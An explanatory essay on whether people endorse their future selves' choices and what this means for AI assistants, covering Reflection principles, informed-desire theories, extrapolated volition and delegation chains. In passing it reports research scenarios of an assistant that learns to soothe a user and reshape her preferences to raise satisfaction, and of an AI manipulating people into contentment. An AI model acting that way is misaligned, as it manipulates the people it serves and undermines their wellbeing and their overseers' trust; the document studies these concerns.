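# How much people endorse the choices of their own future selves

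## Judging a choice before and after it is made

People make many of their choices on behalf of their future selves. A student picks a career that she will still have to work in at fifty. A smoker throws away a packet of cigarettes in the morning because she expects to want it by evening. Afterwards, people approve of what they did, regret it, or forget why it seemed important. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long asked how far people endorse the choices of their future selves, and how far those future selves endorse theirs. The question now also matters in practice to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who want to build assistants that serve a person who will change her mind over the years.

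*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows most of the difficulty. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard all that and help her order fast food. Suppose she gave the first instruction on a Monday morning and placed the order on the Friday evening.

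The *present self* is a person at the time she makes a choice, and the *later self* is the same person at some time after it. Both terms are relative to a choice, and Alice makes two. Alice on Friday is the later self relative to Monday's instruction. She is also the present self relative to Friday's order, for which Alice on Saturday is the later self. Monday's instruction is also a *commitment*, meaning a step taken now that limits or penalises later choices. Locking the biscuit tin and giving a neighbour the key would be another.

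### Four attitudes to a later self

The phrase "identifies with" covers at least four attitudes Alice might have toward her future self, and she can hold some of them without the others.

Alice may feel connected to the person she will be. Psychologists call this *future self-continuity*, and they usually measure it by showing people pairs of circles that overlap more or less and asking which pair best depicts their present and future selves. Alice probably feels it strongly on Monday. She bothers with the instruction because the woman who will live with her illness in twenty years seems to her very much herself. But she can feel this connection without having an opinion on any particular decision her future self will make.

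A person may also predict what her later self will want. Alice does this rather well. She expects to crave a burger by Friday, and that is her whole reason for distrusting her later self and forbidding the burger. Her accuracy does not show that she approves of the craving.

*Trust in advance*, by contrast, is a willingness now to let one's later self decide, before knowing what it will decide. If Alice already knew what Friday's decision would be and agreed with it, letting it stand would show no trust. On Monday she withdraws her trust on only one subject, and she would presumably still let her Friday self pick a film or vote.

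*Retrospective endorsement* is approval that a person gives a choice after making it and living with it for at least a while. Alice can't give it on Monday, before she has chosen, and she can barely give it on Friday evening, when she has ordered but the food hasn't arrived.

A man can feel very close to his older self and still hide the credit card to keep that self from using it. Someone leaving home for university may have only a vague idea of who she will become, and expect to hold opinions she can't yet guess, but still be content to trust her future self with decisions. So a high score on the overlapping circles doesn't by itself show that a person would let her future self decide. Nor does an accurate forecast of what she will want show that she will be glad to have got it.

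*Endorsement* means judging that a choice was, or would be, the right one, which differs from enjoying its results. Alice may enjoy the burger and still think she shouldn't have ordered it. Or she may be served lentils, dislike every mouthful, and be glad the assistant held firm. A bad choice can also turn out well by luck. A drunk driver who gets home safely still shouldn't endorse his decision to drive.

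### Two directions

People may or may not endorse the choices they expect to make later, or the ones they have already made. On Monday, Alice condemns the order she expects to place on Friday. That doesn't settle whether she will endorse Monday's instruction when she looks back on it.

On Saturday, Alice might decide that the assistant should have refused her on Friday, as she had wanted on Monday. Or she might decide that Monday's instruction was an overreaction and regret the commitment instead. People can also come to regret a future choice they approved of in advance. A boy of sixteen who expects to take over the family farm, and thinks he should, may wish at fifty that somebody had talked him out of it.

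Most studies measure what people think of a choice either before or after they make it, but not both. Experiments that offer people a commitment record what they think of a choice they expect to make, and often collect no judgment afterward. Surveys of regret record what people now think of choices they made long ago, but have no record of what they expected to think. To find out whether a person's earlier and later selves agree, a researcher needs both judgments from the same person about the same choice. The timing of the later judgment also matters, because a person may judge the same meal differently an hour later, a few days later and ten years later.

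### Why the two judgments may differ

If they do disagree, what an assistant should do depends heavily on the cause, and at least four things could have caused Friday's order.

The simplest case is new information. On Wednesday the clinic calls to say that it mixed up two patients' results and Alice is well. Her order on Friday now contradicts the wording of her Monday instruction but is consistent with what she wanted from it, and she would have said the same on Monday had she known. The assistant should follow the better-informed judgment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this as a modest repair to the usual methods. The system aims at the preferences a person would have if she knew more, instead of the preferences her behaviour reveals. A more ambitious version aims at the preferences of an *idealized self*, the person one would be with more knowledge, time and reflection.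 That person may never exist, so somebody has to guess what she would think. Even the modest version needs some care, because a hungry person may wrongly claim that her doctor has changed his mind.

Hunger, tiredness and arousal are passing states, which Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, list separately from the effect of time alone. People often plan to wait for the better of two rewards while both are far off, then switch to the quicker one as it comes within reach, although neither reward has changed. Planning one option and then choosing another when the moment comes, with no relevant new information, is a *preference reversal*. Kanwal and Tran also describe preferences as layered, with momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values all present at once. That fits Alice better than treating her as two women with opposed desires. She likes burgers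 and wants to be healthy on both Monday and Friday, but a different layer guides her choice each day.

If Alice's order on Friday comes only from a passing state, the assistant can reasonably stall. It might follow her earlier instruction for an hour, or offer her something else to eat and ask again. But the earlier instruction may also have come from a passing state. If Alice gave it at seven on Monday morning, after a night of lying awake frightened about her heart, Friday's judgment may be the steadier one.

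*Value change*, a lasting change in what a person cares about rather than in factual belief or a passing urge, is harder. Suppose the order comes after a year instead of five days. Alice has the same diagnosis and understands it as well as before, but she now cares less about living to ninety and more about long, greasy dinners with her friends. The repair that worked for the clinic's mistake fails here for a reason given in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*: her new preferences are no better informed or more rational than the old ones. An assistant shouldn't automatically accept every such change, either. People sometimes change their values on purpose, as when someone practises an art in order to learn to appreciate it, but sometimes their wants shrink to fit an oppressive or addictive environment. An assistant would have to find out whether the change is settled and how it came about.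 It would then still have to choose between two sets of values, and no further fact about food or hearts would settle the choice.

It can be hard to tell whether someone has gained information or changed their values. Suppose Alice's brother, who never ate chips, dies suddenly at fifty. She has learned something, but little about her own arteries, and his death may simply change what she thinks life is for.

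Finally, some differences between a person's choices are just noise. If Alice were asked the same question on ten Fridays, equally hungry each time, she might say yes on six and no on four for no particular reason. No single answer would then deserve much deference, and it would be sensible to ask more than once and pool the replies. Pooling would be a strange way to treat a change in values, because averaging the views of a believer and an atheist gives a view that neither holds.

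In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI should go by someone's earlier moral judgment, the later one, neither, or an average when those judgments shift over time. They answer that it depends on why the judgment changed, which they note choices alone rarely reveal. If a person weighs fewer considerations over time because she is getting tired, her earlier judgments are the better guide, but if she is working out what matters to her, the later ones are. Alice's order looks the same whether it resulted from a phone call, an empty stomach, a new outlook or nothing in particular. The assistant would have to ask her or watch for longer, and she may not know the reason herself.

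### Whose judgment a system acts on

On her own, Alice would settle the matter without noticing, because Friday's Alice has the phone and would order the burger. An assistant that remembers Monday's instruction and can refuse the order changes this, because the instruction can now override Friday's wish. The assistant has no neutral option. Placing the order favors Friday's wish, while refusing or doing nothing favors Monday's instruction. Asking "are you sure?" also favors Friday's wish, because Friday's Alice is the one who answers, and she is sure. Waiting an hour gives some weight to each. Any system that serves a person over time will act on some view of whose judgment counts, even if its designers never discussed it.

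Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, a later message overrides an earlier one that conflicts with it if both carry the same level of authority. Both of Alice's messages come from her as the user, so the later one takes precedence by default. This rule works well when someone changes her mind about the title of a slide, but poorly when she gave the earlier instruction specifically so that it would hold even if she later contradicted it.

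Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, leaves more to the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to weigh a person's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and long-term wellbeing separately. Alice's immediate desire is for a burger, and her final goal, at least on Monday, is her health. Her autonomy does little to settle which instruction to follow, since she gave both. The test for how far people should come to rely on the model is whether they "would endorse on reflection" that reliance. Alice may not have made such a judgment on either day.

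Carroll and colleagues model the choice mathematically, with a person in some *cognitive state* at each moment. This state includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions. Each state has its own way of scoring those actions, so before anyone can say which course of action is best, someone has to decide which state's scoring to use. They could use the scoring from her initial state, from whatever state she is in at each moment, or from her final state, applied to everything in retrospect.

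An example with invented numbers shows how much the score depends on when a choice is judged. Suppose the assistant orders fast food on three evenings while Alice gradually comes to approve of it. She would score an evening of fast food at −4 on the first night, 1 on the second and 6 on the third, and she still holds the third night's view afterwards. Refusing scores zero whichever night's view is used.

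| Who scores the evenings | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice as she was at the start | −4 | −4 | −4 | −12 |
| Alice as she is on each evening | −4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Alice as she is at the end | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

The meals are the same in every row, but the assistant should have refused every time if judged by the scores in the first row, and did very well if judged by those in the last. The table doesn't show why her scores rose. New facts, a run of hungry evenings and a new outlook on life would all appear in it as the same change of state. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge something close to this when they observe that a different story about the same numbers can change which answer seems right.

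They also give a second version of Alice's story, in which the assistant itself causes the change. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. So it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it when she gave her first instruction. In this version, the assistant would have caused the rise from −4 to 6 in the table.

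There are three main views on whose judgment should count. The first is that later judgment should decide, so the assistant should do whatever Alice will approve of once she has lived with it. The second is that the self who is choosing now should decide, but Alice chooses on Monday and again on Friday, so anyone who holds this view has to say which of those moments is "now". The third is that no single moment should be decisive, and the assistant should look for a course of action that takes into account Alice's judgments on Monday, Friday and Saturday.

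## The case for letting later judgment decide

At fifty, a woman who trained as a vet knows what the job is like on a winter night, how her back has held up and whether the money was enough. At eighteen she knew none of this. She has also had thirty-two years to think about the decision and hear from colleagues who quit or stayed. If her two selves disagree about whether she should have become a vet, it seems odd to side with the eighteen-year-old.

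People defer to surveyors for much the same reasons. A surveyor has seen far more damp walls than a house buyer has, and the buyer would be foolish to overrule him because she likes how the house looks. A person's later self likewise has more experience of that person's life, and also shares most of her tastes. On the view that later judgment should decide, Alice would do well to follow the advice of her future self, whether from Saturday or from twenty years ahead, if she could get it.

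Alice can't know in advance what she will think on Saturday, so this view needs a way to predict her later opinion. It also needs a way to decide when that opinion deserves deference, since she might be drunk on Saturday. AI researchers have proposed ways to work out what a later self would think, and philosophers of probability have spent forty years studying when to defer to it.

### The later self as an expert

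The best-known statement of the idea is *Reflection*, a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984. It concerns *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it like this:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Cr₀ is a person's credence now, Cr₁ is her credence at some later time, and A is any claim. The vertical bar means "given that". So her current credence in A, given that she will later believe A to degree r, should be r.

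Suppose Nadia has hurt her knee and will have a scan tomorrow. If she learned today that she would be 0.9 confident of a torn ligament after the scan, she should be 0.9 confident already. If she knows only that she is equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.1, she should be at 0.5 today. In general, her confidence now should equal the average of the confidence levels she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

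The original defence of Reflection was a betting argument. Someone who violates the principle will accept a set of bets, some now and some later, that together lose her money whatever happens. Van Fraassen (1995) illustrates this in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* with a boy called Pierino, who owns blocks and marbles. Today he values one block as much as three marbles, but he knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. A trader gives him one block for three marbles today, and next year sells him three marbles back for nine blocks. Pierino ends up with as many marbles as before and eight fewer blocks, although he could foresee the loss and thought each trade fair when he made it. To avoid such losses, he has to price a block today within the range of prices he thinks he may put on it later.

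Pierino expects to value things differently later but takes no account of it. His case is useful here because he makes this mistake without being wrong about any fact.

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to defend the principle with arguments about bets, so he used the example of a weather forecaster. At six in the evening the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, which he will update at eight the next morning. His manual shows that, whatever data come in overnight, his own rules will take the forecast below 20%, so something is wrong with the evening forecast. From this van Fraassen drew a weaker principle, *General Reflection*, which requires a person's current opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold.

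A man might be sure that, however the next year goes, he'll end up thinking he should have broken off his engagement. He is then in roughly the forecaster's position, and can hardly stay confident that the wedding is a good idea. He might object, though, that a year of marriage will have warped his judgment, and critics of Reflection make similar objections.

### Drugs, spaghetti and a persuasive magician

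Briggs collects six kinds of counterexample. In David Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. A woman who is certain she will take LSQ tonight knows that she will later be 99% sure she can fly. Reflection implies that she should be 99% sure already, which is absurd.

In William Talbott's example of forgetting, a man is eating spaghetti for dinner. He expects to forget this meal and to remember only that he has spaghetti about one night in ten, so his later credence that he had it tonight will be 0.1. He shouldn't lower his confidence to 0.1 while he is eating it.

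The betting argument applies to both of these people, which suggests it proves less than it seemed to. Briggs thinks the bets expose self-doubt, a milder fault than holding contradictory beliefs. The woman correctly expects to believe something silly. She could protect herself from a bookmaker by believing today that she can fly, but that would be worse than being open to a losing bet.

*Distorted Reflection* argues that a person should obey Reflection if she is certain that any evidence she takes in will be true and that she will respond to it as she now thinks she should. For example, Nadia already has a view on how likely a tear would be if the scan showed a dark patch. If she sees a dark patch and adopts that credence, she has *conditionalized* on her evidence, which is what the second condition requires.

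To prove this, suppose that three possible scan results would each make Nadia 0.9 confident that her knee has a tear. If she learns today that she will be 0.9 confident, she learns that one of those three results is coming, and nothing more about her knee. She now thinks a tear is 0.9 likely given any one of them. Any weighted average of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.9, so she should be 0.9 confident now.

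Hardly anyone is certain of reasoning well in future, so Briggs also gives a version with a discount:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is how far she expects a later credence of r to exceed what true evidence, properly handled, would support. In the LSQ case, the discount cancels the drug's effect, so her credence that she can fly doesn't change. In the spaghetti case, D is negative because the man's later credence will be far too low.

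Most real cases lie somewhere between full trust and none, as in Patrick Maher's example of Persi the magician. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so eloquent that if he says "heads", you will become certain of heads. His word should raise your confidence only to 95%, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the 10% chance that he is guessing. You expect your later self to be too confident by 5 percentage points, so you discount its judgment by that much, but it is still a very good guide.

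The discount can also be zero because errors cancel out. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock imagine "Rational Joe", who sometimes misjudges his evidence but is as likely to make too much of it as too little. Joe should follow Reflection even though he knows he makes mistakes. Briggs considers this something of a lucky coincidence, since Joe can defer only because he doesn't know which way he will go wrong. Alice can't defer on the same grounds, because she knows which way Friday's hunger will sway her.

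In all of these cases, the later self has authority because the present self approves in advance of the way she will form her opinions. Where Reflection holds, deferring to a later self amounts to trusting one's present way of reasoning, applied to evidence one doesn't have yet. Being later doesn't in itself give a self authority, and in the spaghetti case the earlier self is the expert. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) builds this into the theory by keeping the forward-looking principle for learning and other favourable changes and adding a similar backward-looking one for forgetting and other unfavourable changes.

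That works for facts, but the vet and Alice disagree with their other selves at least partly about values. A counterexample that Briggs invented comes closer to their situation. An agnostic is thinking of taking a PhD at William James University, where all the professors hold that people can choose what to believe, and she expects to become a theist there. Whether she should count this as evidence for God depends on how the university will change her. If it will ruin her standards of evidence, she should ignore her future belief. If it will teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has been missing, she should defer to the theist she will become. If it will do some of each, she should defer only partly.

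Alice expects that after a year of greasy dinners with her friends, she will care less about living to ninety. She could tell herself the same three stories about that year. But the agnostic is asking whether something exists, so her later self will be right or wrong about it, while it is much less clear what Alice's later self would be right about.

### An advisor with full information

In his 1986 paper *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her to want. This informed version has complete and vivid knowledge of her circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want him to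 want clear fluids instead, and Railton holds that this makes clear fluids good for him.

The advisor has to say what he wants for the actual Lonnie, not what he would want for himself. Lonnie may badly need a guidebook, for example, even though an advisor who already knew everything would have no use for one.

If Railton is right, a later self can be an expert on values after all, to the extent that she resembles the advisor. The vet at fifty knows much of what the advisor knows about being a vet. But she knows almost nothing about the life she would have had as a pastry cook, and she may have forgotten how badly she wanted to leave home at eighteen. So the theory supports deferring to real later selves only if people become more like the advisor as they age. Some presumably do, at least on some subjects, but a philosophical theory can't establish that.

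An advisor can also be too well informed. David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that an advisor who had experienced every life open to a person might see that person's actual life as most people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Hardly anyone would accept that advice, however much the advisor knew. A defender of the theory could reply that such an advisor no longer cares about the person in the right way, but would then have to say how far the idealization should go. Anyone who wants an AI to act on people's improved judgment has to decide this too, and the main proposals differ considerably on it.

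### Asking a machine to work it out

The most ambitious proposal, and one of the oldest, comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. He argued that a very powerful AI should aim at "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wished to be, where "our" refers to humanity as a whole. The AI would predict what people would want under those conditions and act where their wishes agreed.

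Yudkowsky starts with an easy case in which Fred can choose one of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves him better than giving him what he asked for, and he would agree as soon as someone told him. Yudkowsky would call this a short *distance* to extrapolate, because Fred as he is now could easily understand the decision. The distance grows as an AI imagines a Fred who has learned and changed more. Yudkowsky calls it *spread* when the AI can't predict where Fred would end up, and *muddle* when the extrapolated Fred would contradict himself.

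He would give extrapolated people strong power to stop the rest of us from doing something we would predictably regret, but he would have the AI meet a much higher standard before acting on a positive instruction that nobody alive can understand. This seems right even for one person's affairs. If the vet's future self could send back only "don't marry him", the eighteen-year-old could comply and still marry somebody else later. Following "Move to Peru and tell nobody why" would take much more trust.

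Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has worked on a related approach called *indirect normativity*. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good Christiano would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The approach is indirect because people describe a way of finding out what is valuable instead of writing it down themselves, and the AI aims at whatever the answer would be.

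The AI can act on its best guess about what the person would conclude without first carrying out the reflection, just as a man can buy his sister a present without asking her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI considering some drastic step thinks there is a 70% chance that the reflective person would rate it at 10 and a 30% chance that she would rate it at −50. The expected value is 7 − 15 = −8, so the AI should not take the step, even though she would probably approve. Christiano relies on this sort of caution to keep the AI's behavior sensible while the answer is unknown. It works only if the AI's guesses are reasonably accurate, since an AI that put the chance of the bad rating at 5% would go ahead.

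He also suggests having the reflective person judge actions instead of whole worlds. Worlds are so large that people might have to think long enough to become very different people before they could evaluate one properly. Actions are "close to home". The reflective person would still have to understand what each action leads to but, according to Arbital, only as well as the AI does. If she would like an action because of a consequence the AI can't foresee, her approval can't guide the AI anyway.

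Christiano had tried to make the idea fully precise in 2012 by defining value as the output of a computer program that could in principle run for a very long time. He later saw drawbacks. An AI might be unable to reason about anything so abstract. The definition also depended on hypothetical people quite unlike any who exist, who might reach bad conclusions, or just different ones from ours. His next version used people who live ordinary lives.

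### A chain of tomorrows

It appeared in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded. Most of the report is about how to get an AI to tell people honestly what it knows, at least where they could understand the answer. One example is whether a diamond is still in a vault when somebody may have tampered with the cameras.

Honesty of this kind wouldn't let anyone ask the AI whether its plans for the next thousand years are good. The answer might depend on ideas that nobody has yet. People may one day have to decide, for instance, whether an alien form of life matters morally, and they may not currently have the concepts to do it. The report's suggestion is to ask each person only about the near future:

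1. The AI predicts various ways the next 24 hours could go for a person, and she judges how good each of them is for her.
2. She also chooses whom to hand over to. The default is a near-future version of herself, "because I trust similar versions of myself". She can name somebody else, for example if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely.
3. Whoever she chose then does the same, judging the next day and choosing a successor. This happens over and over.
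4. The successors gradually learn more, until some of them understand the far future well enough to have opinions about it. The AI treats those opinions as the original person's own.

This is a *delegation chain*, a series of selves each of whom trusts the next to judge what she can't yet judge herself. The AI predicts what the successors would say, so nobody has to wait for them. Christiano wants the predicted people to be very similar to the ones who will really exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them.

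He also cares a good deal that each year be judged by someone from the year before, rather than by the people living in it. Suppose a person today wants to know whether things are going well in 2030. Life then may be too strange for her to judge, but she shouldn't simply ask the people of 2030, because an AI might have manipulated them into contentment. She should ask the person of 2029, after learning from the person of 2028 that 2029 was going well.

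This makes the proposal less one-sided than "let later judgment decide" suggests. The distant successors decide in the end only because each self along the way has looked one day ahead and trusted the next self enough to hand over. The chain also fits the conditions in *Distorted Reflection* rather well. Tomorrow's self will have nearly all of today's memories and will probably handle evidence in nearly the same way. If the next 24 hours include a dose of LSQ, today's self can see that and plan a different day. Christiano imagines something like a list of approved influences, where a person decides which books, friends and experiences she wants to shape her and doesn't have to inspect every influence for hidden tricks.

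Christiano acknowledges that a distant successor might have a strong reason to hide a mistake. She might realise that the chain took a wrong turn long before her, but if she reports it, the AI will steer toward some other future and she will never exist. He says it isn't clear how to handle this. Real later selves don't have this problem, because a fifty-year-old can admit she regrets becoming a vet without threatening her own existence.

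### Reliance on an assistant

By comparison, Claude's constitution sets a modest test, which is whether people "would endorse on reflection" their reliance on the model. Askell and Carlsmith give everyday examples. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can write it for her. If she has said she wants to get better at programming, the same help may be a disservice. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, and the passage was worded the same on its website at the end of May.

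Askell and Carlsmith don't say how much reflection they have in mind. The coding example seems to need about a minute. But a student of twenty who hands all her coursework to an AI might approve after a minute's thought, and again after a week's, then be furious at thirty when she finds she can't do her job. The model has to choose which of these selves to consider, as well as predict what she would think. Carlsmith doesn't regard an idealized self as the final authority, and has written at length about why.

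The two of them take a similar view of their own document. They expect parts of it to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect", and Anthropic intends to revise it as it learns more. The later judges in this case will at least be real people who have seen how the models behaved.

In the other cases they aren't, as the following comparison shows.

| Proposal | Whose judgment counts | How far ahead |
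|---|---|---|
| Railton's advisor | An idealized self with full information | No date; she advises on the present choice |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Idealized versions of everyone, as an AI predicts them | As far as the predictions stay clear and people's wishes agree |
| Indirect normativity | An idealized self who has finished reflecting | No date |
| Delegation chain | Predicted selves or chosen successors, living ordinary lives | One day at a time, for as many days as it takes |
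| Claude's constitution | The user, as she would be after some reflection | Unstated |

None of the proposals in the table consults an actual later self, such as the vet at fifty, because the decision can't wait thirty-two years. Developers come closest when they train a model on hindsight feedback, where people rate an action once its consequences are known, but even they rarely wait long.

The proposals therefore depend on both the quality of the later judgment and somebody's ability to predict it. The more idealized the judge, the harder the prediction is to check. Nobody can check an AI's claim that Alice would give up burgers after ten thousand years of reflection, but if it predicts that she'll be glad of the lentils by tomorrow, she can find out whether it was right. The delegation chain's great advantage is that it starts with predictions that people can check. It also depends most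 directly on how ordinary people regard the selves they will be tomorrow, and on whether they are right to trust them.

### How often can a handover go wrong?

When a person leaves decisions to tomorrow's self, the handover is sound if that self deserves the trust. Even if each handover is very likely to be sound, a long series of them may not be. If each daily handover is sound with probability 0.999, the chance that all of them are sound for a year is 0.999^365, or about 69%. With a probability of 0.99, the chance is only about 3%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often people are wrong to trust tomorrow's self.

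Longer periods require much more reliable handovers. For a 90% chance that every daily handover over fifty years is sound, each one could have at most about a 1 in 170,000 chance of failing.

Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that the handovers are independent, so that earlier good ones don't change the chance that the next is good. That is probably false. Perhaps a few people are gullible every day and everyone else never is. If one person in a thousand were gullible, the average daily figure would still be 0.999, but 99.9% of people would get through the year without a bad handover. At the other extreme, if no chain ever had more than one bad handover, only 63.5% would. So with a daily figure of 0.999, the share of people who get through the year without a bad handover must lie between 63.5% and 99.9%. With 0.99 it could be anything from 0 to 99%, so we learn very little from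 the calculation. If the same AI makes every prediction in the chain, its failures will probably cluster. That improves the odds of a year without a bad handover, but it also means that when one person's chain goes wrong, many other people's may go wrong with it.

The calculation also assumes that a bad handover can never be corrected. If a person had a 0.1% chance of going off course each day, and a 5% chance of getting back each day after that, she would be on course about 98% of the time in the long run. Whether she gets back depends on what went wrong. The effects of LSD wear off no matter who is in charge. But someone who has joined a cult will choose a fellow member as her successor, who will choose another, so nobody in the chain will want to leave.

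Even if each day's self has good reason to trust the next, the chain could end somewhere the first self would hate. Each self trusts the next because the two are so similar, but small differences add up, and after ten thousand days the last self may have almost nothing in common with the first. Trust doesn't automatically pass along a chain. I may trust my brother, who trusts a friend I wouldn't trust. A supporter of the chain would say that this is how people grow wiser, and that the first self's horror may only show how much she had to learn. That could well be true, but the same defence could be given for a chain of selves who had changed without growing wiser.

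Christiano accepts that the process is a bit scary, but replies that it's not really worse than what already happens when each of us uses our own faculties to chart a course for the next year. This reply has merit. Between eighteen and fifty, the vet went to bed some 11,700 times, each time leaving her life to the person who would wake up the next morning. If each handover had a 0.999 chance of being sound, the chance that all of them were would be about one in 120,000. Yet plenty of people reach fifty in a state their younger selves would have been content with. Either people are far more reliable than 0.999 from one day to the next, or they recover from most of their bad days.

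But they need help to recover. The vet had friends who told her when she was being an idiot, and a bank that noticed when she stopped paying the mortgage. The chain would have to predict all of that correctly too. Her mistakes also mostly affected herself and a few people near her, whereas the last judge in the chain might direct a very powerful AI. And the comparison shows only that the chain is no worse than ordinary life, which people may not manage very well. Christiano has said he doesn't have much confidence that we can become the kind of people we would want to defer to. He guessed that humanity will lose about 10% of the future's potential value through mistakes in deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through harder ones. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has debated the question with him for years, put the total loss from bad deliberation at well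 over half.

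## The case for the self who is choosing now

Some philosophers argue that a girl of fourteen may be right not to follow the judgment she will hold at thirty, even if she knows for certain what it will be and that she will be sane and well informed then. Much of the trouble with deferring to a later self has been the risk that she will reason badly or that an AI will mispredict her, but this argument applies even without those risks.

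### Gladness that the choice creates

People often decide by imagining how they will feel afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and took this as a reason to work. That seems sensible. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason the same way. With the hidden premises written out, her argument is:

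1. If I have a baby now, I will later be glad that I did.
2. That later preference will be reasonable. Nothing will have misled me, and I will judge at least as well as I do today.
3. Whenever I can foresee such a preference, I should already share it.
4. So I should prefer to have a baby now.

Harman thinks the girl should wait, because a baby now would make it much harder for her to get an education and she would be better prepared to be a mother later. Yet the first two premises can both be true. In this argument, being glad means preferring what happened to the alternative, whatever one's mood. At thirty the woman loves her son and wouldn't exchange him for the child she might have had at twenty-five. She may even admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and it would be odd to call her confused.

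The argument fails at its third premise, which Harman calls Reflection for Desires. The premise copies van Fraassen's principle about beliefs, but beliefs always aim at the truth, and whether Nadia's ligament is torn doesn't depend on when she asks. What a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, and that changes. The mother's preference is reasonable at thirty because she loves her son, but at fourteen she has no son to love, so it isn't reasonable yet. Briggs's discount on a later self's opinions can't repair the premise, because it corrects for mistakes and the mother isn't making one.

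A quicker objection is that if the girl waits, she will love the child she has later and be glad of that too, so the same reasoning supports both having a baby now and waiting. This shows that something is wrong with the reasoning, but Harman doesn't think it explains enough. People who expect to be glad either way usually conclude that both options are fine, but it still isn't fine to have a baby at fourteen.

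The girl also can't just pick the option that would leave her gladder. Harman imagines Mary, who has a career and four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would find the thought of life without it unbearable, but if she didn't, she would feel only mild satisfaction at having been sensible. An assistant that aimed for the strongest possible approval from Mary's future self would tell her to have the baby.

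Harman makes the same argument about parents who refuse a cochlear implant for a deaf baby and later love the deaf adult he becomes. She thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which is controversial, but her case against the third premise requires only the weaker claim that the parents aren't required to prefer leaving him deaf. People also use this reasoning about abortion, where studies of women who were granted or denied one can at least test the first premise.

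The reasoning works in many ordinary cases. If the evening really will be better spent on the paper, that fact makes working the right choice and also makes the writer glad of it the next day. Her gladness is then good evidence that she chose well, but it doesn't make the choice right. Harman lists several things that spoil the evidence: the gladness might be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, come from love for somebody, or arise because the person can't identify with who they would otherwise have been.

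The last of these applies to many careers. The vet at fifty may be glad of her choice because the work suited her, which would have been useful to know at eighteen. Or she may be glad because thirty-two years as a vet have made her someone who can't imagine being a pastry cook. She would say much the same thing in either case, and she might have said it about being a pastry cook if she had become one.

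Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, is harsher, and thinks this sort of reasoning always compares the wrong things. To use invented scores, a man who chose a bleak novel over a frothy one might afterward rate having read the bleak one at 2 and the frothy one at 1. If he chose the frothy one instead, he might rate having read it at 9 and the bleak one at 5. He would be glad of his choice either way, but he should compare the 2 with the 9, and asking whether he'll be glad doesn't make that comparison.

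The reasoning also leaves out what a person wants at the time of the choice. In Pettigrew's pregnancy case, a woman can conceive now, while she has a virus that would very probably give her child cancer at around forty, or wait three months until it clears. She would come to value either child equally, so her present preference for waiting breaks the tie. The choosing self therefore has a say, but a large enough difference between the later scores could outweigh her present preference.

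### The planner, the tempted self and the one who looks back

The one rule Harman does not reject is that perhaps a person should do something if she would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not doing it. The teenage mother is not a counterexample, because she would be glad either way. The rule would fail if people could develop a reasonable aversion to a choice that had been right, and Harman leaves open whether they can.

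In the 1990s the philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a similar test for when to stick to a plan. One of his examples is a pianist who has dinner every night with a friend who loves wine, then plays in a club. In the morning the pianist plans to refuse a second glass, because it spoils his playing. At dinner he wants the wine more than to play well. After the show he looks back on what he did. The case involves three selves: the planner, the tempted self and the one who looks back.

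If only the self at the moment of action counts, the pianist should drink, and his plans will fail him when he needs them. But if his plans are binding just because he made them, he has to follow even the silly ones. Bratman's *no-regret condition* in effect lets his later self decide between the self who planned and the self who is acting. He has reason to stick to his plan if he would be glad afterwards that he had, and would regret it if he hadn't.

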